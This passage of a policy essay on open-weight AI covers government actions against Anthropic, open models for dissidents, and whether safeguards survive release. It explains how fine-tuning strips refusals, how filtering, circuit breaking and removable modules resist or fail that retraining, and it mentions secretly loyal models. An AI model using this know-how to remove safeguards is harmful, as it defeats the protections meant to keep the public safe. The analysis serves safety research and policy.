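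The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular company needs a license for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries but applied it to foreigners everywhere. The essay also casts doubt on whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, because the user receives answers, not the weights. Rozenshtein found the government's theory plausible but pointed out that the House had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that many members thought the law didn't already cover it. S&P Global (2026) reports that a Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

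Commerce lifted the order before any court had ruled on it. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, and had promised the government earlier access to future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the order if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, whose exact terms remain secret. Spencer Fane notes that the department set no criteria for reimposing it and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026) observes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed that plan.

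Many advocates of restraint want the government to have the power to stop dangerous models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days before the order, with protections against political favoritism. Anthropic objected to the lack of a fair and transparent process in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Without such a process, an administration could switch off a model because it disliked the company, or because journalists and opposition parties found the model useful. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive more than two-thirds of what American companies spend on AI, so orders to these three companies could interrupt most of the supply to American businesses.

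Officials can't do this to models that people have already downloaded. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Anthropic's servers were effectively a chokepoint, so the order took effect within hours.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The dispute with the Pentagon was about what the government could do with a model it was already using. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. Its terms prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to require its AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until February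 27 to agree, but Anthropic refused on February 26.

On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) note in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* that neither man cited any legal authority. The Pentagon made the formal determination on March 3 and three days later ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

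Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the department had used two laws. In California, a judge blocked one designation in March and ruled against the government in August. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the court found the designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In Washington, an appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, though it acknowledged that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (*Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). In September, the appeals court ruled that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

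The designation did not shut Anthropic down. Government lawyers told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But other AI companies now know that the government may retaliate if they refuse a government request, and that the courts may take months to decide whether it acted lawfully. Few of the businesses and charities that depend on AI companies could afford such a lawsuit.

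In this dispute, the appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A capable open model on the Pentagon's own servers would remove that risk, because the developer couldn't change it or switch it off. But the developer also couldn't stop the Pentagon from using it for mass surveillance. Publishing weights frees users, including governments, from depending on their vendors. While the Pentagon depended on Claude, Anthropic's refusal was a small check on the state.

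Wider competition also weakens a company's ability to check the government by refusing to help it. If five companies sell equally good models, the Pentagon can replace the one that objects. Competition therefore makes it harder for a government to cut off citizens' access to AI, but a company's refusal to help with surveillance does less to protect them.

### What open models offer dissidents

Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation, which supports activists under authoritarian governments, makes a strong case for open models in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in Journal of Democracy. He imagines a dissident who needs AI to plan a protest in one night. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her requests, her government can demand them, and a spy or disloyal employee can steal them. If she runs a model on her own laptop, her plans stay there.

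Closed AI services also limit who has access. Gladstein points out that they generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which billions of people don't have. Governments can also restrict foreign services. *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #9*, from the Human Rights Foundation, describes a Russian proposal that could block ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini unless the companies ran them on state-controlled infrastructure. A Russian journalist who had already downloaded a model could keep using it offline.

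Gladstein has helped train activists to use AI and has seen them build apps for the families of political prisoners and tools for communicating when the internet is down. He is an advocate, though, and he doesn't say how many of these ran on local models. He admits that local AI is at an early stage and that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants activists need. A dissident who rents a server for a larger model has to trust the company that owns the server.

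A local model isn't completely safe either. The police can seize the laptop or infect it with spyware. A government can block Hugging Face, the main download site, and the US government could order it to remove a model, since it now belongs to Nvidia, an American company. Most of the best open models come from Chinese developers, who are subject to a government that many dissidents oppose. Those developers can't see what she types if she stays offline, but they decided what the model learned. Even with these limits, a local model gives her protection that no vendor's promise can, because a company can't hand over plans it never received.

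### A hundred times the compute

The dissident's government can download the same model. Suppose it has a hundred times as much compute as its opponents, so it can run 10,000 copies if they can run 100. If each copy reads one message a second, the government can read 864 million messages a day, enough for 20 from each of 43 million people. Secret police once needed huge numbers of officers and informers for this work, and some of them could refuse or leak. In this case, the open model gives the government the obedient workforce that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about.

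Publishing the weights probably adds little to what China's government can do. It does more for a smaller authoritarian government with no AI industry of its own, which might otherwise have to buy AI from a foreign company that could refuse to sell.

How much the government's advantage matters depends on the task. A group needs only one copy of a good enough model to plan a protest, translate testimony or check published election results for signs of fraud, even if the government runs thousands. Hacking, propaganda and weapons research are contests, so the result depends on how capable each side is compared with the other. Open weights are valuable to weak groups for tasks that need only one good copy, but they don't make those groups equal to the government in a contest.

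Extra copies of an AI have diminishing returns. If research progress rises only with the square root of the number of copies, a hundredfold advantage in compute produces ten times the progress. That would still be a large lead, and it could grow if the leader used its discoveries to build better AI.

The stronger side may also have a better model, and estimates of the capability lag can't include unannounced models. A group planning a coup would have strong reason to keep its best model secret. Open weights set a minimum for what everyone else can use, but the group could still succeed if its own model were far enough ahead.

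Mark Zuckerberg argues that large institutions can use their greater computing power to hold off small groups of wrongdoers. If he is right, a government or a large AI company could hold off small groups of citizens in the same way.

Open weights help more when the people defending democracy have their own computing power. If insiders at an AI company tried to take power, a government could run open models on publicly owned computers to secure its networks without asking that company for help. A parliament or a court could use open models to check a ministry's claims. These models would be most useful against plotters with only a small lead in AI, and least against a government that had turned on its own citizens.

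### Oversight, transparency and divided control

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend measures that deal more directly with secret or exclusive control, including some inside the companies. A developer can train its models to refuse to help with a coup, record how its own staff use the strongest models, and require several people to approve any change to a model's instructions. These rules would make it hard for one engineer to plant a hidden loyalty in a model. They are weaker against a chief executive who can dismiss the people who check. OpenAI's experience before the Hugging Face attack also shows that staff can record a warning without the company's leaders understanding how serious it is.

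Transparency gives outsiders a chance to object. Companies could publish the rules their models follow, what their unreleased models can do, and how much compute they devote to internal work. A legislature that knew a company had a much better hacking model than the army's could act before anyone used it. But a company that had trained a model to be secretly loyal to someone wouldn't disclose it. Independent auditors would need to examine the weights and training data to find such a loyalty, and they might still miss it if the model behaved badly only in rare circumstances. Publishing the weights would let many more people search, though they too would struggle without the training data.

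Divided control means that no single person or institution controls the most powerful AI alone. Several companies, the legislature, the courts and different parts of the executive could all have access to models of similar strength. For military AI, the law could require a second authority to approve any change to whose orders the system accepts. Divided control is the most direct remedy for exclusive access, and it requires giving the model to dozens of trusted institutions rather than the millions of people who could download open weights. Thieves could steal the model from any of the extra holders, but the holders can keep records and withdraw access.

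The same principle can apply to the government's power over AI companies. Commerce was able to act against Fable 5 in secret and without consulting other agencies. Congress could limit an emergency suspension to a few days unless a judge reviews the evidence and approves it. Under that rule, the government could still have stopped a dangerous model that Friday evening, but it would have had to defend the decision by the following week.

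Dividing control of advanced AI among institutions works only while those institutions remain independent. If one party controls the legislature, the executive and the courts, giving each branch its own copy of the AI changes little. Private groups with their own open models would then be among the few with capable AI outside the government's control, even if they had much less compute.

None of these measures gives a government a new reason to need its people. Citizens can protect elections, courts and the right to protest while the government still depends on their work and taxes. But Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

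## Can open weights be released with safeguards that last?

If safeguards survived publication, much of the conflict over open weights would disappear. Dissidents, hospitals and governments without an AI industry could run capable models on their own machines, and a criminal with the same file would get no dangerous help from it. Developers can't yet build such lasting safeguards into a frontier model. Researchers have kept dangerous biological knowledge out of small models, even after a fair amount of retraining, with little loss of other abilities. No method works nearly as well for hacking.

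### Why trained refusals don't last

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training. Developers add refusals later, with far less data, which changes how the model responds to a dangerous question but leaves most of its knowledge intact. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that calls the result a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. Someone who retrains the model only has to remove the wrapper, which is much less work than teaching a model virology from nothing.

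OpenAI reported that a copy of its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, refused almost no unsafe requests after some further training and kept its general abilities (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which this happened with ordinary, harmless data. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters could make it less safe without noticing. Someone who removes the safeguards on purpose can publish the altered copy, so others don't need the skill to do it themselves. Casper and colleagues report that people have already altered thousands of open text models in this way.

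Casper and colleagues expect that enough retraining on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to increase how much retraining that takes. Researchers measure the amount in tokens of text and in *steps*. A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of text.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous biology in the first place. Their software searched every training document for terms typical of research on dangerous pathogens. The strict version dropped every document with at least two of these terms, 8 to 9 percent of the total. A less strict version, used in the last stage of training, passed the suspect documents to a small AI model that picked out the harmless ones to keep. This checking used less than 1 percent as much computing as the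 training.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter, and tested them on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the standard multiple-choice test, so they removed the questions that other models could guess and added a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading.

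The team then retrained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects, and the models' scores stayed low. Earlier defenses had failed within several hundred steps, often sooner.

This is a large improvement on a weak record. The retraining took about 17 hours on two chips, so the price of computing wouldn't deter anyone. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good material would be a bigger obstacle. Their roughly 24,000 documents came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its data and tests, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. They acknowledge that nobody has measured how much protection this difficulty gives.

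It is also uncertain whether the method works on large models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in this experiment, and those models were not trained to follow instructions. Casper and colleagues note that larger models may need stricter filters because they learn more from each document. A capable enough model might infer dangerous facts from harmless ones.

Research on protein models is somewhat reassuring on this point. These models learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, much as language models learn from text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that leaving all viral proteins out of the training data made the models much worse at predictions about viruses, and that the effect grew with model size, up to 3 billion weights. Performance on other proteins hardly suffered.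 The models could not readily generalize from one family of viruses to another, so they needed data from a family to model it well. The paper still concludes that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary.

OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. The company cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained without that cut. Casper and colleagues take this to suggest that results depend on how a developer filters. Halving the data is much weaker than removing a subject, because a model trained on half the papers in a field can probably still learn most of what the papers have in common.

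### When the user supplies the missing material

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they read the relevant summary first. Anyone with an open-weight model can connect it to a search engine or a folder of papers, so filtering protects much less against knowledge that is easy to find.

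Filtering can still help. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the answer, a person could often find it without the model. They also meant their questions to be trivial for anyone who had the summary, so the test measured reading more than expertise. Planning a laboratory procedure from forty papers that partly contradict each other is much harder. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and the same may be true of models, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test on large models. Filtering probably helps most with the practical know-how that biologists rarely write down, since a user would struggle to supply it to the model.

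### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

Filtering works best when an ability depends on precise facts that appear in only a small part of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues think this is why filtering succeeded with dangerous biology while other researchers had little success with toxic language. A model needs specific facts to explain how a virus spreads, but not to be rude. The filter also has to be broad enough, since Casper and colleagues find that removing a whole scientific field gives more durable results than removing a niche topic. Virology is a convenient target because a developer can leave out most of it and still sell a good office assistant.

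Hacking has no such boundary, because finding a flaw in a program requires understanding how the program works, and a model learns that from the same code, manuals and bug reports that teach it to write and repair software. Removing them would make it a worse programmer. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a conflict between safety and commercial value, since programming is among the most useful things a model can do. A model can also check its guesses about software immediately by running the program, but no test on a laptop will show whether a biological virus would grow.

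A developer can still leave texts that are explicitly about attacks out of the training data. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss better at hacking supports the same conclusion. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 practice challenges and saw little improvement. It failed mostly for reasons unrelated to security: it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Developers are trying hard to fix these general weaknesses. If they were what held gpt-oss back, then a model that works through long tasks more reliably will also hack better, even if its developer never intends that.

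### Training a finished model to resist tampering

Another approach aims to make a finished model's dangerous knowledge unusable. In *circuit breaking*, developers train the model further to scramble its internal activity on a set of dangerous texts while preserving it on a set of harmless ones. Other methods simulate an attacker's retraining and train the model to withstand it.

O'Brien and colleagues compared circuit breaking with filtering. Circuit breaking worked about as well against ordinary questioning and better when the user supplied dangerous material, because the model struggled to use a passage even when it contained the answer. But fine-tuning the model on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly removed this protection, while the same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models. Combining the two methods gave the best results overall. No combination held up when an attacker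 could both retrain the model and supply the material, and anyone who downloads open weights can do both.

The team also tried teaching models false information about dangerous biology. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and it often raised the models' scores, perhaps because even false texts made them more familiar with the subject.

Developers of tamper-resistant training often report that their methods withstand further training on thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same methods, the best withstand only several hundred training steps. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Bengio and Clare's group reports that training on fewer than 100 examples can undo methods meant to make a model "unlearn" a subject.

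Published figures are also hard to compare, because each team chooses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) attempts to set a common standard by testing 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Until developers use a standard like this, a team's claim that its own safeguard resists tampering is weak evidence, because the team chose the attacks.

### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

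Filtering leaves a developer with a single model that is bad at virology for everyone, including vaccine researchers. To serve those researchers as well as the public, the developer would have to train two models, which is very expensive for frontier models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid this. Most of the researchers work at the technology company AE Studio, and they collaborated with Anthropic.

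For each sensitive subject, their method, called GRAM, adds a small module to every layer of the model. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, while the shared part of the model learns from them only some of the time. Knowledge of virology therefore ends up mostly in its own module. Deleting that module leaves a model much like one that never trained on the papers.

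The team measured ability by how well a model predicts text on a subject, compared with an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 1 means it does equally well, and 0.6 means it does only as well as the ordinary model did 60 percent of the way through training. They began with a tiny model and two million children's stories:

| | Removable modules | Separately filtered models |
|---|---|---|
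| General text | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Topics the model should keep | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| A removed topic, stories about deadlines | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Neither method brings a removed topic close to zero, because much of what helps a model predict a story about deadlines is ordinary English.

Roland and colleagues then trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. One training run produced five versions of the model, which roughly matched five models trained separately on filtered data. General ability stayed close to normal. They also tested leaving half the training data unlabeled, as a developer with trillions of tokens might have to. On removed subjects, the models then scored 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering, because filtering missed the unlabeled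 material.

There is less evidence on durability than there is for filtering. Roland and colleagues used about half a million tokens in their retraining test, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They say this represents a limited attacker, and they expect more retraining to recover some of the lost ability, as it would with a filtered model.

| Method | Largest model tested | Retraining it withstood | Cost to ordinary ability |
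|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | 6.9 billion weights | 10,000 steps, about 300 million tokens | None found outside biology |
| Training against tampering | Varies by study | Several hundred steps in outside tests | Often serious when the protection lasts |
| Removable modules | 5 billion weights | About half a million tokens, the only amount tried | Small |

In tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, removal seemed to work better as the models grew, when each was compared with an ordinary model of the same size. But Roland and colleagues note that the bigger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. Someone planning an attack cares about how capable the model is in absolute terms, so a very large model without its virology module could still be more help than a small model with one.

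The cybersecurity result is also weak evidence about hacking ability, because the team trained the module on academic papers and measured how well the model predicted such papers, not whether it could hack computer systems. They concede that it may be impossible for any method to separate abilities that overlap heavily. They also don't know how the modules would be affected by the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Dario Amodei has cited this research as a reason for hope about open weights, but Anthropic has not used the method in any of its products and is not sure it ever will.

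If this works at scale, a company could publish a model without its dangerous modules and offer the full version to vetted laboratories. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests a similar arrangement for closed models, with a filtered version for the public and a complete one for trusted users. Most people would get nearly everything they want from open weights, but the company would still control the most sensitive knowledge and decide which laboratories to trust. That is much less power than control over the whole model, though a virologist in a country the company distrusts would still have reason to object.

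### Testing the worst case before release

Since safeguards may fail, a developer can ask how dangerous the model would be without them. The usual safety tests measure how often a model refuses, which reveals little about a copy that somebody has retrained. In OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues therefore retrained the model as an attacker might. They assumed a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing and collect expert data, but could not train an equal model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods to make one copy for biology and another for hacking.

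On OpenAI's biology tests, the retrained copy beat the company's closed model o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On these, the copy averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1. Without hints, the hacking copy failed every simulated network attack. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that neither copy reached OpenAI's "High" level of danger. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

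This is a much better basis for publishing a model than a count of refusals, but it can overstate or understate the risk. Wallace and colleagues did not give rival open models the same treatment, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. But they used fairly simple tools and did not try restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out, so a real attacker might do better. The result also describes what was possible in August 2025, and people with the weights can use any training method or tool that researchers have invented since.

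Few developers followed OpenAI's example at first. Casper and colleagues read the documentation available in October 2025 for ten of the most downloaded open model families released that year, each from a different organization. Six developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported a worst-case test, for gpt-oss, and none reported training against tampering. Some may have done this work without publishing it, but outsiders can't rely on tests they haven't seen.

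### Frameworks and staged release

By late 2026, at least some open-weight developers had endorsed such tests. Z.ai wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues together with Concordia AI, a Chinese organization that works on AI safety. It calls worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning a "necessary step" before releasing a frontier open-weight model. Developers should judge the model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, and should treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. The framework then sorts models into three zones:

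- **Green:** the risk is acceptable even if somebody strips the safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages, for example to vetted researchers first.
- **Red:** the developer should suspend the release.

Tse and colleagues also want developers to review the combined effect of successive releases, which addresses the objection that each model can look harmless compared with the one before it. But they give no score at which a model changes zone. They instead recommend an overall judgment that includes how well society could cope with an attack, which a developer eager to publish could make too leniently. The framework describes how Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages but gives no results from a worst-case test of that model. Unless governments require such testing, outsiders will depend on developers to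 run the tests and publish the results.

Staged release is most useful against hacking, where filtering is weakest. Z.ai let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 first, then opened it to more users through its own service, and published the weights last. During the earlier stages, defenders can look for flaws in their own systems and the developer can still withdraw the model. The delay mostly helps organizations that can install fixes quickly. In biology, a few extra weeks make little difference, so keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights matters more. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from the American AI company Thinking Machines, proposes staged releases, support for defenders, and research into whether dangerous abilities can be separated from general intelligence.

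Developers could also stop short of full release by keeping part of a model on their own servers, tying the model to particular secure chips, or encrypting it so that it runs only with their cooperation. Casper and colleagues treat these as possible intermediate stages with serious practical problems. Splitting a model slows it down, for example, and current encryption methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights. All of these options also let the developer cut users off, which many people choose open weights to avoid.

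Like withholding weights, each of these methods protects the public only if nearly every developer of comparable models uses it. Developers might all accept filtering out dangerous biology knowledge, because it costs little and few customers need that knowledge. But a developer that removed enough hacking knowledge to matter would also make its model worse at programming, and would lose customers to competitors that had removed nothing.

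## Could governments restrict open weights, and whom would the rules favour?

Safeguards that drive away a developer's customers will probably stay rare unless a rule binds all developers. As of early December 2026, no US federal law stopped a company from publishing a model's weights. In July 2024, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government to monitor open models and prepare to act, but said the evidence did not yet justify restrictions. The Biden administration put export controls on model weights in January 2025, but only on those of closed models, as an essay in Just Security notes. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop these controls.

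A new rule could apply at any of five points, each with its own gaps:

| Where the rule applies | What it could stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, before release | New releases by companies the government can punish | Developers abroad and weights already public |
| Websites that host weights | Easy downloads, including copies without safeguards | File-sharing networks, foreign websites and private copies |
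| Cloud companies and business users | Commercial use, and large models on rented chips | Criminals with their own machines, and hosts abroad |
| Chips | Some training of more capable models | Smuggled chips and models that already exist |
| Distillation | Mass copying through a closed developer's service | Answers already collected, and developers' own advances |

### Rules on developers

By December 4, members of Congress had proposed three main bills on frontier models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

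- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organizations to assess models and would set no binding federal safety standards.

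The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026), an earlier text of the third bill, lists releasing weights among the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk, so a developer might not be able to rely on tests of the closed version. Catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident.

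The definition leaves out information available in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". So a developer probably couldn't excuse a release by pointing to a rival model that gives the same information. That would help when many releases each add a little risk. But another clause counts help with weapons only if it "is not publicly available", and a lawyer could argue that anything a downloadable model offers is publicly available.

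The July text applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A common estimate of training compute is:

*operations = 6 × weights used for each token × training tokens*

DeepSeek built R1, the model that alarmed Washington in January 2025, on its earlier V3. V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to DeepSeek's technical report. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. The open models of 2026 are larger, but Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much data it used for Kimi K3, so outsiders can't estimate its training compute the same way. The regulator could raise the threshold but not lower it, so if developers learn to train dangerous models with less compute, more of those models will fall below it.

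The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10²⁵ operations used in training. Below it, developers of free and open-source models don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. They must still publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Above the threshold, the law presumes "systemic risk" and the exemption ends. Developers must then test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents, even if they give the weights away.

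The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also deny the exemption to models whose licenses restrict large commercial users, so Kimi K3 probably wouldn't qualify at any size. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. The act covers foreign developers who offer models in Europe, and the Commission can fine them or order them to withdraw a model. But a withdrawal order can't delete downloaded copies, and a fine is hard to collect from a company with no European business.

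American bills would meet the same problem, because most capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Hedlin wants the United States to make building its own safer open models a national priority. That would give hospitals and businesses a better choice, but criminals could still use whichever model helped them most.

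Time is also short. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. Open models are four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, so by then somebody will probably have published one that matches today's best closed models.

A rule written for closed models could also affect open ones. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes another bill, which would require leading AI companies to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their powerful models. A company that has published its weights can do this only on its own servers. If the requirement covered copies held by other people, no covered company could publish the weights of a powerful model. Otherwise, people could keep using an open model after a shutdown order.

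Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that the power to cut off access does little, because it reaches only a lab's customers and dangerous people were never customers. Krikorian is right about people who already have a capable open model, but some dangerous people have been customers. The hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state in 2025 were using Claude, and Anthropic closed their accounts.

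American courts may limit any licensing rule. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unsettled whether the Constitution protects weights as speech, and advises legislators to include free-speech protections either way. A rule that lets officials delay publication without a deadline or a chance to appeal would be more vulnerable to a court challenge than one based on narrow tests and quick review.

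For now, the federal government supervises frontier models without a statute. The administration had not published its framework by mid-October, so it was unclear which models were covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The White House has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to Hashim and colleagues. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws passed in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, after strong opposition from supporters of open models.

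### Websites, cloud companies and business users

Hugging Face alone hosts about two million open models, by Krikorian's count. A government could order it to remove particular models or to check for copies with their safeguards removed. This would stop casual users, but not anyone who can use a file-sharing network or a Chinese site such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Removal would work best within hours of a release, before many people had copies, but people often discover dangerous abilities later.

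Rules on cloud companies could do more to limit misuse of the largest models, because most criminals would have to rent chips to run them. The rules could require hosts to check who their customers are and watch for signs of an attack. But if hosts read customers' requests, customers lose some of the privacy that led many of them to choose an open model. Attackers could also rent chips in another country or use a smaller model on their own hardware.

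Banning American businesses from using Chinese models would be a much blunter measure. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would apply to an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, a version that an American startup has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. The answer would matter to the coding company Cursor, which built its model on a Chinese one. Since 89 percent of American companies' spending on open models goes to Chinese ones, a ban would immediately hurt law-abiding customers. Some would move to closed American models and pay more.

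When a Commerce Department order restricted Fable 5, a closed model, in June 2026, an open alternative appeared the next day. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any company could download it and run it on its own hardware, according to Lawfare. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Both models must have been in preparation before the order, but the order gave foreign customers a new reason to want them.

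### Chips and training over the internet

Governments can control chips more easily than files. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) argues that chips are scarce and physically traceable, while anyone can copy software at almost no cost. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise expects export controls to work only if they target the right chokepoints.

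Chinese companies have long been able to avoid the limits on chip exports by renting Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows this loophole. It requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad.

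The rule doesn't mention open weights, but it may restrict their supply more than any other American measure now in force, whether or not the next Kimi model would have been dangerous. It could also raise prices, because companies that sell closed models can charge more when open models lag further behind.

Smuggling weakens chip controls. Hashim and colleagues report that in December, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed, and he said he had been unaware of it. Another essay in Just Security concludes that export controls can gain time but can't determine who leads in AI once published weights let people everywhere build on each other's work. That seems right about existing models, but chip controls could still delay more capable successors, giving defenders more time.

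Developers might also avoid controls by spreading training across many sites, so that no single site needs enough chips to attract attention. Training normally happens in one data center because the chips must constantly exchange results. In *distributed training*, groups of chips in different places train separately for a while, then exchange compressed updates to the model over ordinary internet connections.

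So far these efforts are small. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights that volunteers around the world trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the formula above, training it took roughly 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about a seventh of DeepSeek V3's total and less than 1/200 of the threshold in the July FRONTIER text. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest distributed runs used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier runs, but were growing 20-fold a year while frontier runs grew fivefold. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years. Such rapid growth is easier from a small base, so it will probably slow.

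People who pool their chips to train a model still need advanced chips, so controls on chip sales would affect them too. Rules on developers would be harder to enforce. If hundreds of people in twenty countries each contribute a few chips, officials may not find anyone who counts as the developer, and no single participant could stop the training.

### Distillation

Others besides Anthropic want action against large-scale distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls it theft and has threatened sanctions, according to Techdirt (2026), a technology news site that opposes the idea. OpenAI, which offers an open-weight model itself, has also warned against distillation, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

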